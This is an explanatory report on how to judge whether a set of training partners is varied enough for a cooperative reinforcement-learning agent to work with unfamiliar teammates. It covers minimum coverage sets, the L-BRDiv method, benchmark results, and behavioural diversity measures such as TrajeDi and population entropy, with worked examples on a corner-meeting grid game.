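# How to judge whether a set of training partners is varied enough for an agent to work with new teammates

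## Why an agent needs varied partners, and why the possible partners cannot be listed

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, two or more software agents learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. Researchers usually train teammates together, but an agent trained this way often does badly with a new teammate, even a competent one, because the two have learned different ways of doing the same task. The common remedy is to train the agent with many different teammates, in the hope that any new teammate will resemble one of them closely enough. Whether this works depends on which teammates the training included.

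Terms vary between papers, so in this report the *learner* is the agent in training, a *partner* is any teammate paired with it, and the *partner set* is the collection of partners used to train it. Most of the evidence about partner sets comes from small two-player games: grid worlds, the cooking game Overcooked and the card game Hanabi. Larger teams, and teams that include people, may behave differently.

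### Two agents with no agreed meeting place

Suppose two agents stand on a five-by-five grid and earn a reward only when both are in the same corner, which can be any of the four. At each step, an agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay still. Both see the whole grid, and neither can send a message. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (Rahman, Fosong and colleagues, 2022) uses a game of this kind, in which two opposite corners give a reward of 1 and the other two give 0.75.

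A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history of observations. "Walk to the top-left corner by the shortest route" is a policy, and so is "follow the other agent". The *return* is the total reward a team earns in one episode (one play of the game from start to finish), usually with later rewards discounted. A *convention* is one of several ways to coordinate, each of which works only if both sides follow it. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) gives the example of driving on the right, which keeps cars apart although no driver knows where the others are going. On the grid, going to a particular corner is a convention. A *best response* to a partner is a policy that earns the highest possible return with that partner. If the partner always walks to the top-left corner, the best response is to go there too.

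Two agents trained together will settle on some corner and earn a high *self-play return*, which is the return a policy earns with the partner it trained alongside. The same policy's *cross-play return*, earned with a partner from outside its training, can be far lower. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that learn in self-play to avoid collisions by swerving. Each pair settles at random on left or right, so robots from separate training runs crash half the time.

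In the card game Hanabi, agents can score far lower with new partners than with the partners they trained with. Players see everyone's cards except their own, can give each other a limited number of hints, and can score at most 25 points. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained twelve agents with the same self-play method, varying the network design and the random seed. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own training partners and 2.52 with one another. One agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard the first card", but its new partner understood it as "play the second card".

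### The decentralised decision model

Most of this research describes a game as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, each agent receives its own observation, which may reveal only part of the world's state, and chooses an action. The actions together determine the probabilities of the next state, and every agent receives the same reward. This repeats for a number of steps called the horizon. "Decentralised" means that each agent decides using only its own history, without access to what the others have observed. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) gives the full definition.

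To the learner, a partner with a fixed policy is part of the environment, because that policy affects the probability that a given action by the learner leads to a given next state (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*). Moving to the top-left corner earns the reward with one partner and nothing with another, even though the grid and the rules are the same. J(π, σ) is the expected return when the learner follows policy π and the partner follows policy σ. A best response to σ is a π that maximizes J(π, σ).

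### Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

Two research problems concern unfamiliar teammates but have different goals. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) posed the problem of ad hoc teamwork, which is to build a single agent that can work well with teammates it has not met, without prior agreement. Its test draws a team at random from a pool of agents, checks that the team can reach a minimum score, and replaces one member with the agent under test. The better of two candidates is the one that scores more over many such substitutions. The tester cannot improve the teammates. The pool may be infinite, limited only by some general bound such as a top speed of two metres per second.

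In zero-shot coordination, as Hu and colleagues defined it, several designers each build an agent and cannot consult one another about the result. They may agree only on a learning algorithm, and they need one whose agents will succeed together at their first meeting. Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten levers. Two players each pull one, and they earn a reward only if they choose the same lever. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. The nine have no labels to tell them apart, so a player who picks one of them matches a partner who does the same one time in nine, for an average reward of about 0.11. The sensible choice is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that both players can single out.

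That choice is sensible only if the other player reasons in the same way. It gets no reward with agents from ordinary self-play, which settle on one of the nine levers with higher rewards. Treutlein and colleagues use the same game to distinguish zero-shot coordination from ad hoc teamwork, which amounts to finding a best response to some distribution of teammates, who may themselves be poor at coordinating with strangers. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) describes methods for zero-shot coordination as built to avoid specialised conventions, and as failing with partners that use them. Later papers often apply the name "zero-shot coordination" to any meeting with an unseen partner, so a reader cannot tell from the name alone which problem an experiment addresses.

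Partner sets matter most for ad hoc teamwork, where the learner must cope with conventions that its teammates already hold. Ad hoc teamwork remains an open problem. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library with a benchmark study, compared algorithms given comparable computing budgets and found that none was consistently the best.

### The goal in formal terms

Let T be the partner set used in training and E the set of partners the learner will meet afterwards. Training on T yields a learner L(T), the policy with the highest average return over the partners in T. The quality of T is then the average return of L(T) with the partners in E:

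- L(T) = the policy π that maximises the average of J(π, σ) over all σ in T
- quality of T = the average of J(L(T), σ) over all σ in E

The task is to choose T so that its quality is high, without knowing E. If E were known, one could train on E itself. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) averages the quality over test sets drawn uniformly from all possible partners. Drawing them uniformly is a substantive assumption, because it gives every possible partner equal weight, whereas a real deployment will favour some partners heavily. An average can also hide a total failure with one partner if results with the rest are good.

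E must be restricted because some partners make success impossible for any learner. Stone and colleagues require every agent in the pool to belong to at least one team that reaches the minimum score. Rahman and colleagues (2022) count a partner as feasible if some policy can earn more than a chosen threshold with it, so a lower threshold admits more partners.

### Counting the possible partners

A designer cannot train the learner with every possible partner because there are too many. On the grid, two agents can each occupy any of 25 cells, which makes 25 × 25 = 625 joint positions. The simplest kind of partner has no memory and makes no random choices, so its policy assigns one action to each joint position. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the number of such policies as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states.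 With five actions and 625 states, there are 5^625 policies, or about 10^437. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 10^428 seconds.

There are many more possible partners if partners can have memory. A partner with memory can act differently in the same position depending on what happened before, for example by waiting in a corner only if the learner approached that corner earlier. Its policy assigns an action to each history instead of each position. The number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of histories. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) lists the totals for Patrolling, a benchmark problem that also has five actions. One agent has 5 deterministic policies for one step, 5^31 for two steps, 5^931 for three, and 5^27931 for four,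 a number with more than 19,000 digits.

These totals include many duplicates. As Oliehoek and colleagues point out, two policies behave identically if they differ only in situations that neither ever reaches. Many policies remain even after the duplicates are removed. If both agents start in the centre of the grid and make three moves, the partner chooses once at the start, once for each of the learner's five possible first moves, and once for each of the 25 possible sequences of two moves. That makes 31 choices with five options each, so there are 5^31, or about 5 × 10^21, different ways to play three moves.

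The number of possible partners is infinite because partners can choose at random. One of the test partners that Rahman, Cui and Stone wrote for the corner game heads for a particular corner 55 per cent of the time and for each of the others 15 per cent of the time. Any other set of probabilities defines another partner. Requiring partners to be competent does not rule these out, since a learner can watch where its partner is going and follow it to the corner it has picked.

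### Why drawing partners at random does not help

Rahman, Cui and Stone warn that a learner may earn low returns if it trains with a limited number of policies drawn uniformly at random. In the grid, drawing a memoryless policy this way is the same as rolling a five-sided die for every joint position to choose the partner's move, so the partner nearly always wanders. Starting from the centre, it has about a 1 in 26 chance of walking straight to one of the corners in its first four moves. The probability that it heads for the top-left corner by a shortest route from every joint position is about 10^-299. A learner could train with thousands of such partners and get almost no practice at recognising where a purposeful partner is going.

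Designers can instead draw partners from trained policies, which do have a purpose, but the sample then inherits the biases of the training algorithm. Sriraman and colleagues observe that such collections over-represent common conventions and contain few inferior or hard-to-find ones. *PopGen* (2026) reports that in Overcooked, partner sets from plain self-play and from Fictitious Co-Play, which adds partners saved partway through training, consisted mostly of partners that fetched onions. Learners trained on those sets earned no reward with their worst held-out partners (partners used only for testing).

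Sriraman and colleagues correct the imbalance by grouping the trained policies by convention, drawing a convention with equal probability, and then drawing a policy that follows it. This gives rare conventions as much weight as popular ones, but it cannot add conventions that the collection lacks. Other researchers try to fill those gaps. Rahman, Cui and Stone look for a minimum coverage set, the smallest collection that contains a best response to every possible partner. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone*, keep generating partners with which the current learner fails.

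### Three questions about a partner set

Because the possible partners cannot be listed, researchers judge a partner set by properties they can measure, and they usually call the desired property diversity. This can mean that the partners differ from one another, that they require different responses from the learner, or that they resemble the teammates the learner will meet in deployment. A partner set can meet any one of these criteria without meeting the others.

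Partners can differ in their actions and the paths they take, yet require the same response from the learner. If one partner reaches the top-left corner along the top edge and another reaches it along the left side, the best response to both is to go to that corner. Rahman and colleagues (2022) call such differences superficial and illustrate them with a field that has two landmarks, A and B. Training with partners that all go to A by different routes teaches the learner to go to A, so it fails when a new partner goes to B. A set with one partner for each landmark would have prepared it better, even if their routes were less varied.

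Conversely, partners can behave almost identically and call for opposite responses. Suppose two partners both walk to the nearer end of the top edge and differ only in its middle cell, where one turns left and the other right. Their policies agree at 600 of the 625 joint positions, so a measure that compares actions across all positions would show almost no difference between them. Yet if they start in that middle cell, they finish in opposite corners. To find out whether partners call for different responses, one has to check whether a policy that earns high returns with one also earns high returns with the other.

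There is experimental evidence that more varied behaviour does not ensure better coordination. In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) generated the most behaviourally diverse partner set in their Overcooked comparison, but it led to worse coordination with new partners. They attribute the difference to how well a set helps the learner infer what its partner is doing. This result comes from one game, but it is enough to refute the assumption that greater behavioural diversity always helps.

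No calculation on the partner set alone can show whether it resembles the teammates in deployment, because that requires information about who those teammates will be. Sriraman and colleagues note that people may favour quite different conventions from those that reinforcement learning tends to find. In Hanabi experiments by Hu and colleagues, a self-play agent's scores with similarly trained agents were a poor guide to its scores with people. It averaged 20.99 points with agents trained in the same way from different random seeds, but 9.15 with people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts.

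Jing and colleagues deliberately built this kind of mismatch into their benchmark, where agents learned with trained partners and were tested with hand-written ones. The agents were sequence models meant to adapt from the record of recent play, and they often did worse than a random baseline. The unfamiliar partners may explain only part of this result, because the models also showed no clear improvement as they gained experience with a partner.

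Real teammates can also differ from training partners in how readily they adapt. In most partner sets, each member sticks to one convention, so the learner always does best by following. Some real teammates would change their plan if the learner gave them a reason to. On the grid, a partner might head for a corner with a reward of 0.75 but be willing to follow the learner to one with a reward of 1. A learner trained only with partners that never switch, one for each corner, has practised meeting at every corner but has never had a reason to try leading.

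## Deciding what must be covered: one best response for every possible partner

A designer cannot list every possible partner, but many partners call for the same response, so the list of responses may be short. Rahman, Cui and Stone build a criterion on this observation. They define a *coverage set* as a set of learner policies that contains at least one best response to every possible partner. With J(π, σ) again standing for the expected return of learner policy π with partner σ, a set C is a coverage set if, for every σ:

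- the highest J(π, σ) among the policies in C = the highest J(π, σ) among all policies

In the paper, this condition must hold after every history of play, not only at the start of an episode. Adding policies to a coverage set leaves it a coverage set, so the set of all policies is also a coverage set, though a useless one. A *minimum coverage set* is a coverage set in which removing any one policy would leave some partner without a best response.

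Both kinds of set consist of responses. To get a set of partners, Rahman, Cui and Stone look for one partner per response, for whom that response is best. A learner that does well with all of these partners must have learned all the responses. It then has a suitable response for anyone it meets, provided it can work out which one to use.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) traces the term to work by Becker, Zilberstein, Lesser and Goldman (2003) on planning for two cooperating agents. The survey applies it to an agent that does not yet know how its user will weigh several goals, and so can prepare an optimal policy for each possible weighting. *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (Dibangoye, Amato and Doniec, 2012) describes the 2003 algorithm as finding all of one agent's best responses to any policy of the other, then returning the joint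 policy with the highest value. Ad hoc teamwork needs the full set of best responses rather than a single joint policy, because nobody controls the other agent.

### Four meeting points

A one-shot version of the corner game makes the definitions concrete. Each agent picks a corner without seeing the other's choice, and both receive a reward that depends on the two choices. The corners are A, B, C and D, clockwise from the top left. The payoffs are those of Weighted Cooperative Reaching, one of the games in Rahman, Cui and Stone's experiments:

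| Learner's corner | Partner goes to A | Partner goes to B | Partner goes to C | Partner goes to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

A partner may choose at random, so four probabilities a, b, c and d, which add up to 1, describe it completely. The learner's expected return from each corner is then a weighted sum of the payoffs in that corner's row:

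- corner A: 10a + 6c + 6d
- corner B: 10b + 6c + 6d
- corner C: 6a + 6b + 8c
- corner D: 6a + 6b + 8d

The next table works this out for five partners, including two of the hand-written test partners that favour one corner.

| Partner | Return from A | Return from B | Return from C | Return from D | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 | C |
| A 55%, the others 15% each | 7.3 | 3.3 | 5.4 | 5.4 | A |
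| C 55%, the others 15% each | 5.7 | 5.7 | 6.2 | 3.0 | C |
| A or B, 50% each | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | C or D |
| Each corner 25% | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 5 | A or B |

The best response to a partner can be a corner that the partner never visits. If a partner splits its time equally between A and B, the learner does best at C or D, where it earns 6 every time instead of 10 half the time.

Corner A beats B whenever a > b, C beats D whenever c > d, and A beats C whenever 2a + 3d > 3b + c. Comparisons like these divide the infinitely many partners into four regions, one for each corner, with ties only along the borders. The learner gains nothing by choosing at random, because the return from a mixture of corners is an average of their returns and cannot exceed the highest. The four corners are therefore a coverage set. The set is also minimum, because each corner is the only best response to some partner.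 A partner that always goes to A gives the learner 10 at A and at most 6 elsewhere, and a partner that always goes to C gives it 8 at C and at most 6 elsewhere. B and D are likewise the only best responses to partners that always go there.

### Testing whether a response belongs

Given a finite coverage set, Rahman, Cui and Stone test each member πᵢ with what they call the feasibility problem. Among all partners, find the one that maximises J(πᵢ, σ), subject to the condition that no other member πⱼ does better with that partner:

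- J(πⱼ, σ) ≤ J(πᵢ, σ) for every other πⱼ in the set

If no partner satisfies the condition, πᵢ is not a best response to any partner, and the designer can discard it. In the one-shot game, checking the condition is a linear programme with a, b, c and d as the unknowns. Corner C meets the condition because, with a partner that always goes to C, choosing C earns 8 and choosing the other corners earns 6, 6 and 0.

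Suppose the learner had a fifth option that paid 5 whatever the partner did. For every possible partner, at least one corner earns 5⅓ or more, so the fifth option is never the best choice, even though it never does badly.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a response can pass by tying with others. Suppose a learner picks A or B with probability one third each, and C or D with probability one sixth each. If its partner uses the same probabilities, this mixture and all four corners earn exactly 5⅓. The mixture passes, but the set loses nothing if it is removed. To show that a response is necessary, a designer has to find a partner with which it earns strictly more than every other member. Responses should also be removed one at a time, repeating the test after each removal, because two identical responses each look unnecessary while the other is in the set.

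That mixture earns 5⅓ with every partner, which no single corner can guarantee, so it would suit a learner that knows nothing about its partner and has only one try. A limit of the criterion is that a minimum coverage set leaves out such safe choices, because it describes what a learner should be able to do once it has recognised its partner.

### Why a finite list of responses rarely helps

The feasibility test needs a finite coverage set to start from. In a finite environment, the set of all deterministic policies always works, because it contains a best response to every partner. Once the partner's policy is fixed, the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Oliehoek and colleagues explain that the hidden state of this problem includes the partner's past observations as well as the state of the world. A learner that makes random choices could get the same expected return by drawing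 a deterministic policy at random at the start of the episode and following it to the end. That return is an average over deterministic policies, so at least one of them does at least as well.

Rahman, Cui and Stone state the result for finite sets of actions and states. If the learner has memory, episodes also need a maximum length, or there will be infinitely many histories and so infinitely many deterministic policies.

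The list can be very long, because the learner's possible policies multiply with the number of steps, just as a partner's do. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (Karabulut and Braun, 2026) gives a small example with two actions and two possible observations, in which an agent has 8 policies for two steps, 128 for three and more than two billion for five. Each policy needs its own feasibility test, which searches over all possible partners.

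Planners can shorten the list as they build it. In the dynamic programming method that Oliehoek and colleagues describe, the planner starts with policies for the final step, extends them backwards one step at a time, and after each extension uses a linear programme to discard those that are never best. Each discarded policy also reduces the number produced by later extensions. If half of the eight two-step policies were never best, the next extension would produce 2 × 4² = 32 policies instead of 128.

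However, the full method is not safe for ad hoc teamwork. It prunes both agents' policies in turn, because discarding a poor policy for one agent can make some of the other's policies useless. This works when a planner controls both agents, but a learner's designer cannot assume that an unfamiliar teammate will avoid poor policies, and so can safely prune only the learner's policies.

In some games, neither agent can affect the other's movements or observations. Dibangoye and colleagues prove that an agent in such a game never needs to remember its history, whatever its teammate does. It can choose its action from its current observation and the time step. In one of their examples, two agents try to meet on a grid when each can see only its own location. With 25 cells and five actions, there are still 5^25, or about 3 × 10^17, ways to assign an action to every cell at each time step. They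 note that Becker and colleagues' algorithm, designed for such games, needs a great deal of time and memory because it keeps every candidate policy.

Even a list with no redundant responses can be long. Suppose the agents on the grid can see each other, and a partner goes to corner A only if the learner's first two moves from the centre match a particular pattern. Otherwise, it stays put. There are 25 possible patterns, and so 25 such partners. Each response can begin with only one pattern, so any coverage set needs at least 25 responses. This number grows exponentially with the length of the pattern. Ordinary partners require far fewer responses because the learner can watch and follow them.

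The partners with secret patterns are an extreme case of self-sabotage, in which a partner lowers the team's return with anyone who does not behave like its intended teammate. Researchers disagree about whether "every possible partner" should include them. Rahman, Cui and Stone argue that a method should not rule them out, since teammates may behave that way, but in their experiments they removed information about the teammate from the agents' observations so that such partners could not arise. A designer who wants to exclude them has to say which partners count as possible, and the minimum coverage set will depend on that choice.

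### Accepting a small shortfall

Designers often don't need exact coverage. The *shortfall* of a set of responses with a given partner is the best possible return with that partner minus the best return that any response in the set can earn. A set covers the partners *with tolerance ε* if its shortfall is at most ε with every partner. When ε is zero, this is the original definition.

Here is the largest shortfall for several sets of corners, taken over all partners, including those that choose at random:

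| Responses in the set | Largest shortfall | Partner that causes it |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0 | None |
| A, B, C | 2 | Always D |
| A, B | 2 | Always C, or always D |
| A, C, D | 4 | Always B |
| C, D | 4 | Always A, or always B |
| A, C | 5 | B or D, 50% each |
| C | 8 | Always D |
| A | 10 | Always B |

If a shortfall of 2 is acceptable, A and B are enough. With a partner that always goes to C or D, the learner goes to A or B and earns 6 instead of a possible 8. If the shortfall must be less than 2, the learner needs all four corners. Adding only C to A and B doesn't reduce the largest shortfall, because the learner still falls short by 2 with a partner that always goes to D.

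This is true only if each response is a single corner. If the learner may randomise, three responses can achieve a tolerance somewhat below 2. For example, a set containing B, D and a mixture that goes to A 70 per cent of the time and to C 30 per cent keeps the shortfall below 1.6 with every partner. The mixture is close enough to the best response both for a partner that always goes to A and for one that always goes to C, though it is not the best response to either.

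The table also shows that checking only the partners that stick to one corner can underestimate the largest shortfall. For the set {A, C}, the largest shortfall with those partners is 4. With a partner that divides its time equally between B and D, it is 5, because the learner could earn 8 at B but earns only 3 at A or C.

Repeatedly adding the most useful response can also fail to produce the best set. The best single corner is C or D, with a largest shortfall of 8. The best addition to C is D, which reduces the largest shortfall to 4. The best pair is {A, B}, which has a largest shortfall of 2 and includes neither C nor D.

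Oliehoek and colleagues describe a planning method by Amato, Carlin and Zilberstein (2007) that also uses a tolerance. It discards a policy that never improves the return by more than ε, even if that policy is sometimes the best. Repeating this pruning can make the total loss grow without limit, so Amato and colleagues prune once with the tolerance and afterwards discard only policies that are never best. A designer who trims a coverage set in stages should likewise measure each shortfall against the best possible return, not against the best return left after the previous stage.

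In larger games nobody knows the best possible return with a given partner, so it has to be estimated by training a policy with that partner. The estimate can be too low. For most of its test partners, *JaxAHT* trained a separate agent with that partner alone for 10 million steps. Agents trained with varied partners sometimes earned more with a test partner than the agent trained only with that partner. The paper attributes this to skills that carry over from one partner to another. If the estimate is too low, the shortfall looks smaller than it is, and a set may seem to meet its tolerance when it does not.

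### "Minimum" does not mean fewest

The definition requires only that no member can be removed, so a "minimum" set is not necessarily the smallest possible. Where several responses tie, two sets of different sizes can both satisfy the definition.

Suppose, for example, that each partner always goes to one particular corner, and that the learner has a fifth option, M, which is to wait halfway along the top edge. M scores 10 with a partner that goes to A or B and 0 with any other. Then {A, B, C, D} is still a minimum coverage set, since removing any corner leaves one partner without a best response. But {M, C, D} is also a minimum coverage set, and it has only three members because M replaces both A and B.

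The example depends on the partners being predictable. If a partner can divide its time equally between A and B, M earns 10 with it, while A and B earn 5 each and C and D earn 6 each. The four corners then no longer cover every partner, so M is needed. In a one-shot game where partners can randomise freely, all minimum coverage sets have the same number of members, because each member must be strictly best for some region of partners, where no other kind of response can replace it. Ties matter in practice because designers often work with a fixed list of scripted partners. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) gives the same warning for agents with several goals, that coverage sets are not unique and that constructing the smallest one is "far from trivial".

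### How L-BRDiv searches for the set

Since the full list of responses is usually out of reach, Rahman, Cui and Stone search for part of a minimum coverage set directly, with a method called L-BRDiv (Lagrangian Best Response Diversity). The user chooses a number K. The method then trains K responses, π₁ to π_K, together with K partners, σ₁ to σ_K, so that each response belongs to one partner. It solves this problem:

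- maximise the sum of J(πᵢ, σᵢ) over all K pairs
- subject to J(πⱼ, σᵢ) + τ ≤ J(πᵢ, σᵢ) for every i and every other j
- and subject to J(πᵢ, σⱼ) + τ ≤ J(πᵢ, σᵢ) for every i and every other j

The margin τ is a small positive number. The first constraint requires partner σᵢ to earn at least τ more with its own response than with any other. The second requires response πᵢ to earn at least τ more with its own partner than with any other. Together, the constraints prevent the method from finding the same pair twice.

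In the corner game, without its constraints, L-BRDiv with K = 4 would rank two copies of A and two of B, with a total return of 40, above the four different corners, which total 36. The constraints rule out the duplicates for any positive margin, because one copy of A earns the same 10 with the other copy's partner as with its own. The four different corners satisfy the constraints for any margin up to 2.

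To handle the constraints, L-BRDiv gives each one a multiplier, a non-negative weight that grows while the constraint fails. With K = 4 there are 24 of them. Training goes as follows:

1. L-BRDiv sets up K response networks and K partner networks with random initial values.
2. It draws one response and one partner at random and has them play.
3. It updates a critic, which is a network that predicts the return of each pairing.
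4. It adjusts the two policies. If they belong to the same pair, it pushes their return up. If they belong to different pairs, it pushes their return down, and pushes harder the larger the multipliers on the constraints between them.
5. After every ten policy updates, it raises the multipliers of constraints that fail and lowers the others, though never below zero.
6. At the end, it passes on the K partners, and a separate algorithm trains the learner with them.

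At first the policies are random and break the constraints, so the multipliers rise. In the published runs, the multipliers fell back to zero once the policies satisfied all the constraints. Earlier methods used a fixed weight for low cross-play returns, which can score duplicate responses above a missing one.

The choice of K matters a great deal, but the method gives the user no way to determine the right value. With K = 2, the corner game's best solution is A and B, which covers the partners with a tolerance of 2. With K = 5, there is no fifth corner, so at least one response would have to be a mixture that isn't needed for coverage. The amount of computation also grows with the square of K, because every response has to be compared with every partner, although hardware that runs these comparisons in parallel avoids much of the added time.

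Satisfying the constraints does not prove coverage, because they compare the K responses only with one another. A partner's true best response may be a policy outside that set. L-BRDiv also has the problem seen in *JaxAHT*, because it too relies on reinforcement learning to find good responses.

### What the experiments found

Rahman, Cui and Stone tested L-BRDiv in four two-player games. The first was a repeated matrix game with three actions. The second was Cooperative Reaching, a version of the corner game in which every corner has a payoff of 1. The third, Weighted Cooperative Reaching, has the same grid but uses the payoffs of the running example. In the fourth, Level-Based Foraging, two agents collect three objects, and both must stand next to an object and pick it up at the same time. They can collect the objects in six orders, and each order is a convention.

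The researchers compared their method with BRDiv (Rahman and colleagues, 2022) and LIPO (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2023), which both use fixed weights. Each method generated K partners, and the same algorithm then trained a learner with them. The researchers ran this procedure with four random seeds per method. They scored each learner by its average return with partners they had written by hand.

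| Game | K | Hand-written test partners | Responses L-BRDiv found | Learner's return compared with BRDiv and LIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated matrix game | 3 | 6 | All 3 | Higher |
| Cooperative Reaching | 4 | 15 | All 4 | No advantage |
| Weighted Cooperative Reaching | 4 | 15 | All 4 | Higher |
| Level-Based Foraging | 6 | 8 | 4 in one seed, 5 in three | Higher |

The results fit the theory. In the matrix game, the other methods found only two of the three responses, and in Weighted Cooperative Reaching, only L-BRDiv found all four. In plain Cooperative Reaching, where agents that choose different corners earn nothing, every method found all four corners, so L-BRDiv had no advantage in coverage. BRDiv scored slightly higher than L-BRDiv there, although the confidence intervals overlapped. The researchers explain that partners from L-BRDiv and LIPO sometimes strayed from their route,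 which made the learner less decisive about which corner to choose. Two partner sets can therefore cover the same responses but differ in how well they train the learner.

These conditions favour the method. K was equal to the known number of responses in every game, so the experiments do not show how L-BRDiv performs when the user has to guess. The margin also had to be chosen, and it ranged from 0.1 in Level-Based Foraging to 1 in the matrix game. Many test partners also follow the conventions that L-BRDiv was meant to find. In Level-Based Foraging, six of the eight partners follow the six possible orders of collection, one each. A method that recovers those orders is bound to do well, and partners with less regular behaviour might have shown a smaller gap between the methods.

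The learner also had to work out which partner it was playing with, and in these games its only useful evidence was the reward at the end of each episode. In the running example, a learner that goes to A and receives 6 knows that its partner went to C or D, but not which. If the partner repeats its choice, the learner can find out by going to C next, where it will receive either 8 or 0. Partners that choose at random are harder to identify. A learner trained with one partner per corner has learned to go to C when its partner goes there too, but its training gives it no evidence that C is also the best response to a partner that alternates between A and B.

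L-BRDiv did less well in a broader comparison. *JaxAHT* tested up to 140 combinations of settings per method and game, then ran the best combination with five seeds. The games were two sizes of Level-Based Foraging, two Overcooked kitchens and a reduced version of Hanabi. The three strongest methods overall were Fictitious Co-Play, which is much simpler than L-BRDiv; CoMeDi, which trains each new partner to be incompatible with the earlier ones while still cooperating after a mismatch; and ROTATE, which keeps creating partners with which the current learner falls far short of the best response. Methods that generate all their partners before training the learner, as L-BRDiv does, did notably worse on the larger foraging grid than on the smaller one, while methods that train partners and learner together did about equally well on both.

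## Measuring how differently the partners behave

Checking directly whether partners require different responses usually means training a response to each one. Comparing the partners' behaviour takes less compute, because it needs only their policies or records of their play. Researchers use such comparisons to score finished partner sets, and also as a bonus during training that rewards partners for behaving differently. Some measures compare single actions, while others compare whole episodes, counts of completed subtasks, or written descriptions of strategies.

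### Comparing actions in one position

In two example partner sets on the five-by-five grid, every partner starts in the centre. In the first set, four partners take different first steps (up, down, left and right), but all of them end at corner A, two of them after a detour. The learner therefore needs only one response, going to A. In the second set, each partner heads for a different corner, so the learner needs four responses. These partners take only two different first steps, up for those heading to A and B at the top, and down for those heading to C and D.

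The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* is a common way to compare action probabilities. It relies on entropy, which measures how unpredictable a choice is. A choice whose options have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on has entropy H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …). This is zero if one option is certain, and ln m if m options are equally likely. For n partners in one position, average their action probabilities to get a mean policy, and then compute:

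- divergence = entropy of the mean policy − average entropy of the n partners' own policies

The result measures how much harder it is to predict the next action without knowing which partner is playing. It ranges from 0, when all the partners act alike, to ln n, when no two of the n partners ever choose the same action.

The partners in both example sets make no random choices, so their own entropies are zero. In the first set, the mean policy gives each of the four moves a probability of one quarter, so the divergence at the start is ln 4, or about 1.39. In the second set, the mean policy moves up half the time and down half the time, so the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. The first set scores twice as high as the second, even though it calls for one response and the second calls for four.

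### Comparing whole episodes

A designer can compare trajectories instead, meaning the full sequence of states and actions in an episode. Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, argue that comparing actions state by state is inadequate when agents see only part of the state, because their actions then depend on what they observed earlier. Their measure, TrajeDi, extends the Jensen-Shannon divergence to trajectories. It has a setting γ, between 0 and 1, which determines how far a comparison at one step takes other steps into account:

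- wᵢ(t) = the product, over all steps s, of the probability that partner i gives to the action taken at step s, raised to the power γ^|t−s|
- TrajeDi = the average of ln(wᵢ(t) ÷ the mean of wⱼ(t) over all partners j), taken over partners i, the episodes that partner i produces, and steps t

If γ is 1, all the actions count equally and the result is the divergence between complete trajectories. If γ is 0, only the action at step t counts. Suppose two partners make ten moves each and follow the same rule except in one position, which both reach once. With γ at 1, they score ln 2, the highest possible score for two partners, because neither could have produced the other's trajectory. With γ at 0, they score a tenth of that, about 0.07. Lupu and colleagues added γ because nearly identical policies could otherwise reach the maximum by differing in a single unimportant action.

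On the grid, TrajeDi with γ = 1 gives both example sets a score of ln 4, because all four trajectories differ in each set. The set with four corners no longer scores lower than the set with four routes to A, but the measure still doesn't distinguish between them. Computing TrajeDi also requires the probability each partner would give to the actions in another partner's episode, which recordings alone don't provide. With human partners, estimating those probabilities would require a model fitted to their play.

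Lupu and colleagues tested TrajeDi in a one-step game where one player picks one of ten rows and the other picks one of ten columns. The first two rows both score 1 with the first column, while each of the other eight rows scores 1 with only one column. In each of 50 runs, they trained two policies with a TrajeDi bonus, and trained a third policy to play well with both. The third policies reliably chose the first column, so those from different runs could play together. Without the bonus, policies from different runs did only slightly better than chance when paired. In a longer paper with the same title, Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) also found that the bonus improved the scores of separately trained agents playing Hanabi together.

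The bonus works in the one-step game because the first two rows are different actions with the same best response. Two partners can differ and still both suit the third policy only if they play those rows. This is useful in zero-shot coordination, but less useful to a designer who wants partners that require different responses.

### When random partners raise the score

*Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2021) uses the entropy of the mean policy without subtracting the partners' own entropies. The paper calls this *population entropy*, and its training method, MEP, adds it to the reward. Zhao and colleagues started from a score that adds the partners' average entropy to the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between them, which measures how poorly one partner's action probabilities predict another's. That score requires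 comparing every pair of partners, and it grows without limit if one partner takes an action that another almost never takes. They proved that population entropy never exceeds this score. Population entropy is also bounded and takes much less computation for a large set of partners.

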